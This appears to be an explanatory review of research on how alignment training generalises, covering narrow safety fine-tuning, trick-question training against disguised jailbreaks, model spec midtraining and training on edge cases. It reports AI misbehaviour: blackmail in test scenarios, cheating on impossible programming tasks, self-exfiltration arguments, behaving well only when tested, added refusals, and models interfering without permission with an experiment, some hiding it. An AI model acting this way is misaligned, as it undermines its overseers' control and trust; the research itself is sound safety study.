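The training didn't need to cover many areas, either. In a separate run, all the special cases concerned health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

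The model trained on all 12 areas refused 23.9% of prompts on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. This extra caution can't explain all of the gains, because the model trained on all 12 areas also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

### Transfer from plain requests

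Aligned behaviour can also spread from examples that involve no dilemma. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. Then they did supervised fine-tuning on 500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Many such requests are blunt, such as whether morning or night is the better time to rob a convenience store.

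A larger model revised the answers to fit one of four short constitutions. Three came from traditions in moral philosophy that judge an act by its consequences, by whether it follows moral duties, or by the character it expresses. The fourth required serving humans and deferring to their authority. With each constitution, narrow training made the smaller model much safer on a broad set of harmful requests and improved its behaviour on a category that the researchers had removed from the training data.

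These tests are closer to the training data than the blackmail scenario is, since the model still only has to handle harmful requests. But Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with various moral statements. Even though the training was narrow, a model trained on consequentialist examples agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. The reasons a model learns to give for refusing harmful requests can apparently affect its answers to abstract moral questions.

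Dilemmas can teach a moral framework too. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 highly ambiguous scenarios, each with reasoning written from several ethical perspectives. After reinforcement learning, models applied the intended perspective more consistently to new scenarios. Their alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarian reasoning and 0.450 for duty-based reasoning. The dataset has no clear-cut scenarios for comparison, so these results don't show whether the ambiguity helped. Applying a theory more consistently also isn't the same as behaving better, since people disagree about which theory is right.

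### Trick questions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tested hard examples that have even less to do with safety. They used 72,000 questions based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese forum known for absurd reasoning. One question asks whether deleting all the wrong answers from your homework would make it completely correct. Another asks whether a wallet that got lighter during a shopping trip means its owner is healthier.

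The researchers hoped that practice with such questions would help models notice a harmful request inside an innocent-looking one. They trained three models that reason before answering, then tested them on three collections of disguised or otherwise adversarial requests. They also gave some models ordinary safety training, either alone or after the trick questions. That training used about 2,500 plainly harmful requests and as many harmless ones on sensitive subjects, with no jailbreaks. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge rated unsafe or controversial.

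| Model and test | Original | Trick questions | Safety training | Trick questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, Strata-Sword | 59.4% | 50.0% | 37.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, WildJailbreak | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, SafeDialBench | 56% | 55% | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B, Strata-Sword | 38.4% | 39.6% | 30.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, WildJailbreak | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
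| Qwen3 4B, SafeDialBench | 63% | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B, Strata-Sword | 34.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, WildJailbreak | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, SafeDialBench | 65% | 59% | 59% | 50% |

Training on trick questions alone lowered the rate in eight of the nine comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points over all nine. For Qwen3 4B on Strata-Sword, the rate rose by 1.2 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from no effect with 700 test prompts. When safety training followed, starting with trick questions lowered the rate in all nine comparisons, by an average of 12 points.

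The gains from training on trick questions alone don't seem to come from refusing more. After this training, all three models refused slightly fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts, with rates falling from 4–5% to 2–4.4%. After safety training, the models that had started with trick questions refused 8–9% of these prompts, compared with 6–7.6% for the others. However, XSTest has no harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Training on trick questions alone also lowered scores on one programming test, by 4.9 points for the DeepSeek model and 6.7 points for Qwen3 4B.

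### What the trick questions may have taught

The main weakness of the experiment is that the trick questions came with an unusual training method, on-policy self-distillation. The model being trained writes its own answer to a question. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the same question with a hint that explains the trick and how to answer it. At each token of the answer, training brings the model's probabilities closer to the teacher's by lowering

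$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) + \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, $q_t$ is the teacher's, and KL is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Wang and colleagues did not use this method on ordinary questions, so they can't separate the effect of the trick questions from that of self-distillation. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the hints, and most of them include a complete answer. Training on a stronger model's answers might improve safety even if the questions were ordinary.

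The researchers put 681 of the 72,000 questions, just under 1%, in a category for odd safety-related questions, and others may touch on sensitive subjects. They did not repeat the training without these questions. This small share could matter, because a few hundred well-chosen examples could make a large difference in the experiments on refusal. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once for each model.

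They offer a theoretical explanation for the transfer. It treats a disguise as a change to the surface of a request that leaves its meaning alone, and limits how much the disguise can alter the model's internal representation of the request. Under simplifying assumptions, the average alteration $D$ satisfies

$$D \le \rho\left(\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{E}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right)$$

The symbols are these:

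- $\rho$ is the size of the surface change.
- $\alpha$ is the angle between this change and the kinds of surface change that the trick questions covered. It is 0° if they covered it fully and 90° if they didn't cover it at all.
- $E$ is the model's remaining error in recovering the meaning of trick questions. Training lowers it.
- $\kappa$ measures how much the training questions varied in the direction they covered least, and $\mu$ measures how much their meanings varied.
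- $L$ is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training did not cover.

If $\rho$ and $L$ are both 1 and training lowers $\sqrt{E/\mu}/\kappa$ from 1 to 0.2, the bound for a disguise at 0° also falls from 1 to 0.2. At 60°, it falls only from 1.37 to 0.97, and at 90° it stays at 1. On this account, trick questions help most when they cover many kinds of misleading surface. The bound has no separate term for difficulty, and questions too hard for the model to learn would leave $E$ high. Wang and colleagues did not measure these quantities, so the theory suggests why transfer is possible but doesn't predict how large it will be.

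Their analysis of the models' written reasoning suggests a somewhat different explanation. They compared models that were trained on trick questions before safety training with models that had safety training without them. Both groups worked out the real aim of a disguised request about equally often, with differences of less than two points. But the models that started with trick questions were 14 to 16 points more likely to recognise the request and also apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. If trick questions mainly taught models to see through disguises, the groups should have differed more in how often they recognised the requests.

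The experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty either. The researchers labelled about 33,000 questions as low ambiguity, 16,000 as medium and 23,000 as high, but trained on all of them together. Training on each group separately would be a fairly simple next step, though models don't necessarily get ambiguous questions wrong.

The results don't show a consistent effect of model strength. Trick questions were easiest for the original Qwen3 8B, which scored 3.95 out of 5 on a separate set of them, compared with 3.63 for Qwen3 4B and 2.12 for DeepSeek. It also gained the most safety from training on trick questions alone, an average of 13 points against 7 for each of the others.

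That pattern disappeared with a stronger form of safety training, the verification method from *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*. Starting with trick questions lowered the average rate from 17.4% to 15.1%, but only because DeepSeek's rate fell by about 8 points. The average for the two Qwen models rose slightly. Their rates were already below 8% on two of the three tests, which left little room for improvement.

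### The effect of earlier training

The same examples can teach different lessons to models with different earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec. A model spec describes how a developer wants a model to behave, much like Anthropic's constitution.

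The first test of this used preferences about cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that attributed a set of preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. A second copy was trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences alone. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

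The method also worked on tests like the blackmail scenario. The documents explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on conversations of one user message and one reply. Together, the documents and fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations with written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

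With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar result. But when fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents. Both versions then took almost no misaligned actions, so the test could no longer be used to distinguish them.

Explanations in the spec also helped. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many more detailed rules. After training on the plain rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

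All this makes it harder to study how the best difficulty depends on model strength. Two base models that are equally good at a task may still learn different things from the same dilemma, because they have already learned different reasons for acting well. Researchers comparing model families could easily mistake this for an effect of strength. The experiments with dilemmas don't resolve this, since Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at different scales.

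### The case for training on edge cases

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online forum post, argues that developers should train models on the rare, high-stakes decisions that worry them most. Its author, who spent years building neural networks as models of the brain, gives the example of a network trained to recognise forks. If every fork in training has three to five prongs, the network may well fail on one with two or six, even when lighting and angle are familiar. The solution is to include such edge cases in training.

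In one edge case, a user might argue persuasively that an AI model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model might realise that it could influence people to run the world in a way most of them would prefer. The author recommends generating many such cases and varying details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as setting and length. Without these cases, developers have to hope that good behaviour in small tasks will extend to decisions about power.

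An edge case isn't always a hard example. If a model refuses to copy itself every time it's asked to in a test, the example is easy for that model, however unusual the situation. The argument is therefore more about the breadth of the training examples than their difficulty.

Commenters replied that a model might recognise these strange scenarios as tests and behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Training on the most important decisions also makes them less useful as tests, because good behaviour on them no longer shows that the training has generalised. The post's author accepts that such training could backfire, especially if it teaches a capable model claims about its own goals that it later decides are false.

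Anthropic's experience supports part of this reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. Yet Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. These models differ in many other ways, so the near-test training may not be the reason. But Kutasov and colleagues found in experiments that such training lowered misalignment on the test but not on the broader assessment. The advice data may avoid this problem, because it covers similar conflicts while the scenarios in which the AI itself must choose are kept for testing.

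A model that does well on one test can still fail others. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for new failures. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that could remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, but has to run it anyway. Five Claude models, all from Opus 4.5 onwards, each interfered without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. They always told the team what they had done, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

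The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Still, the Claude models had apparently learned to avoid deception more reliably than to accept a decision they judged wrong. Training in ethical reasoning might encourage a model to act on its own moral conclusions, though models from several other companies interfered about as often. Attackers can also exploit ethical reasoning by presenting a harmful act as a morally necessary compromise, as Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*.
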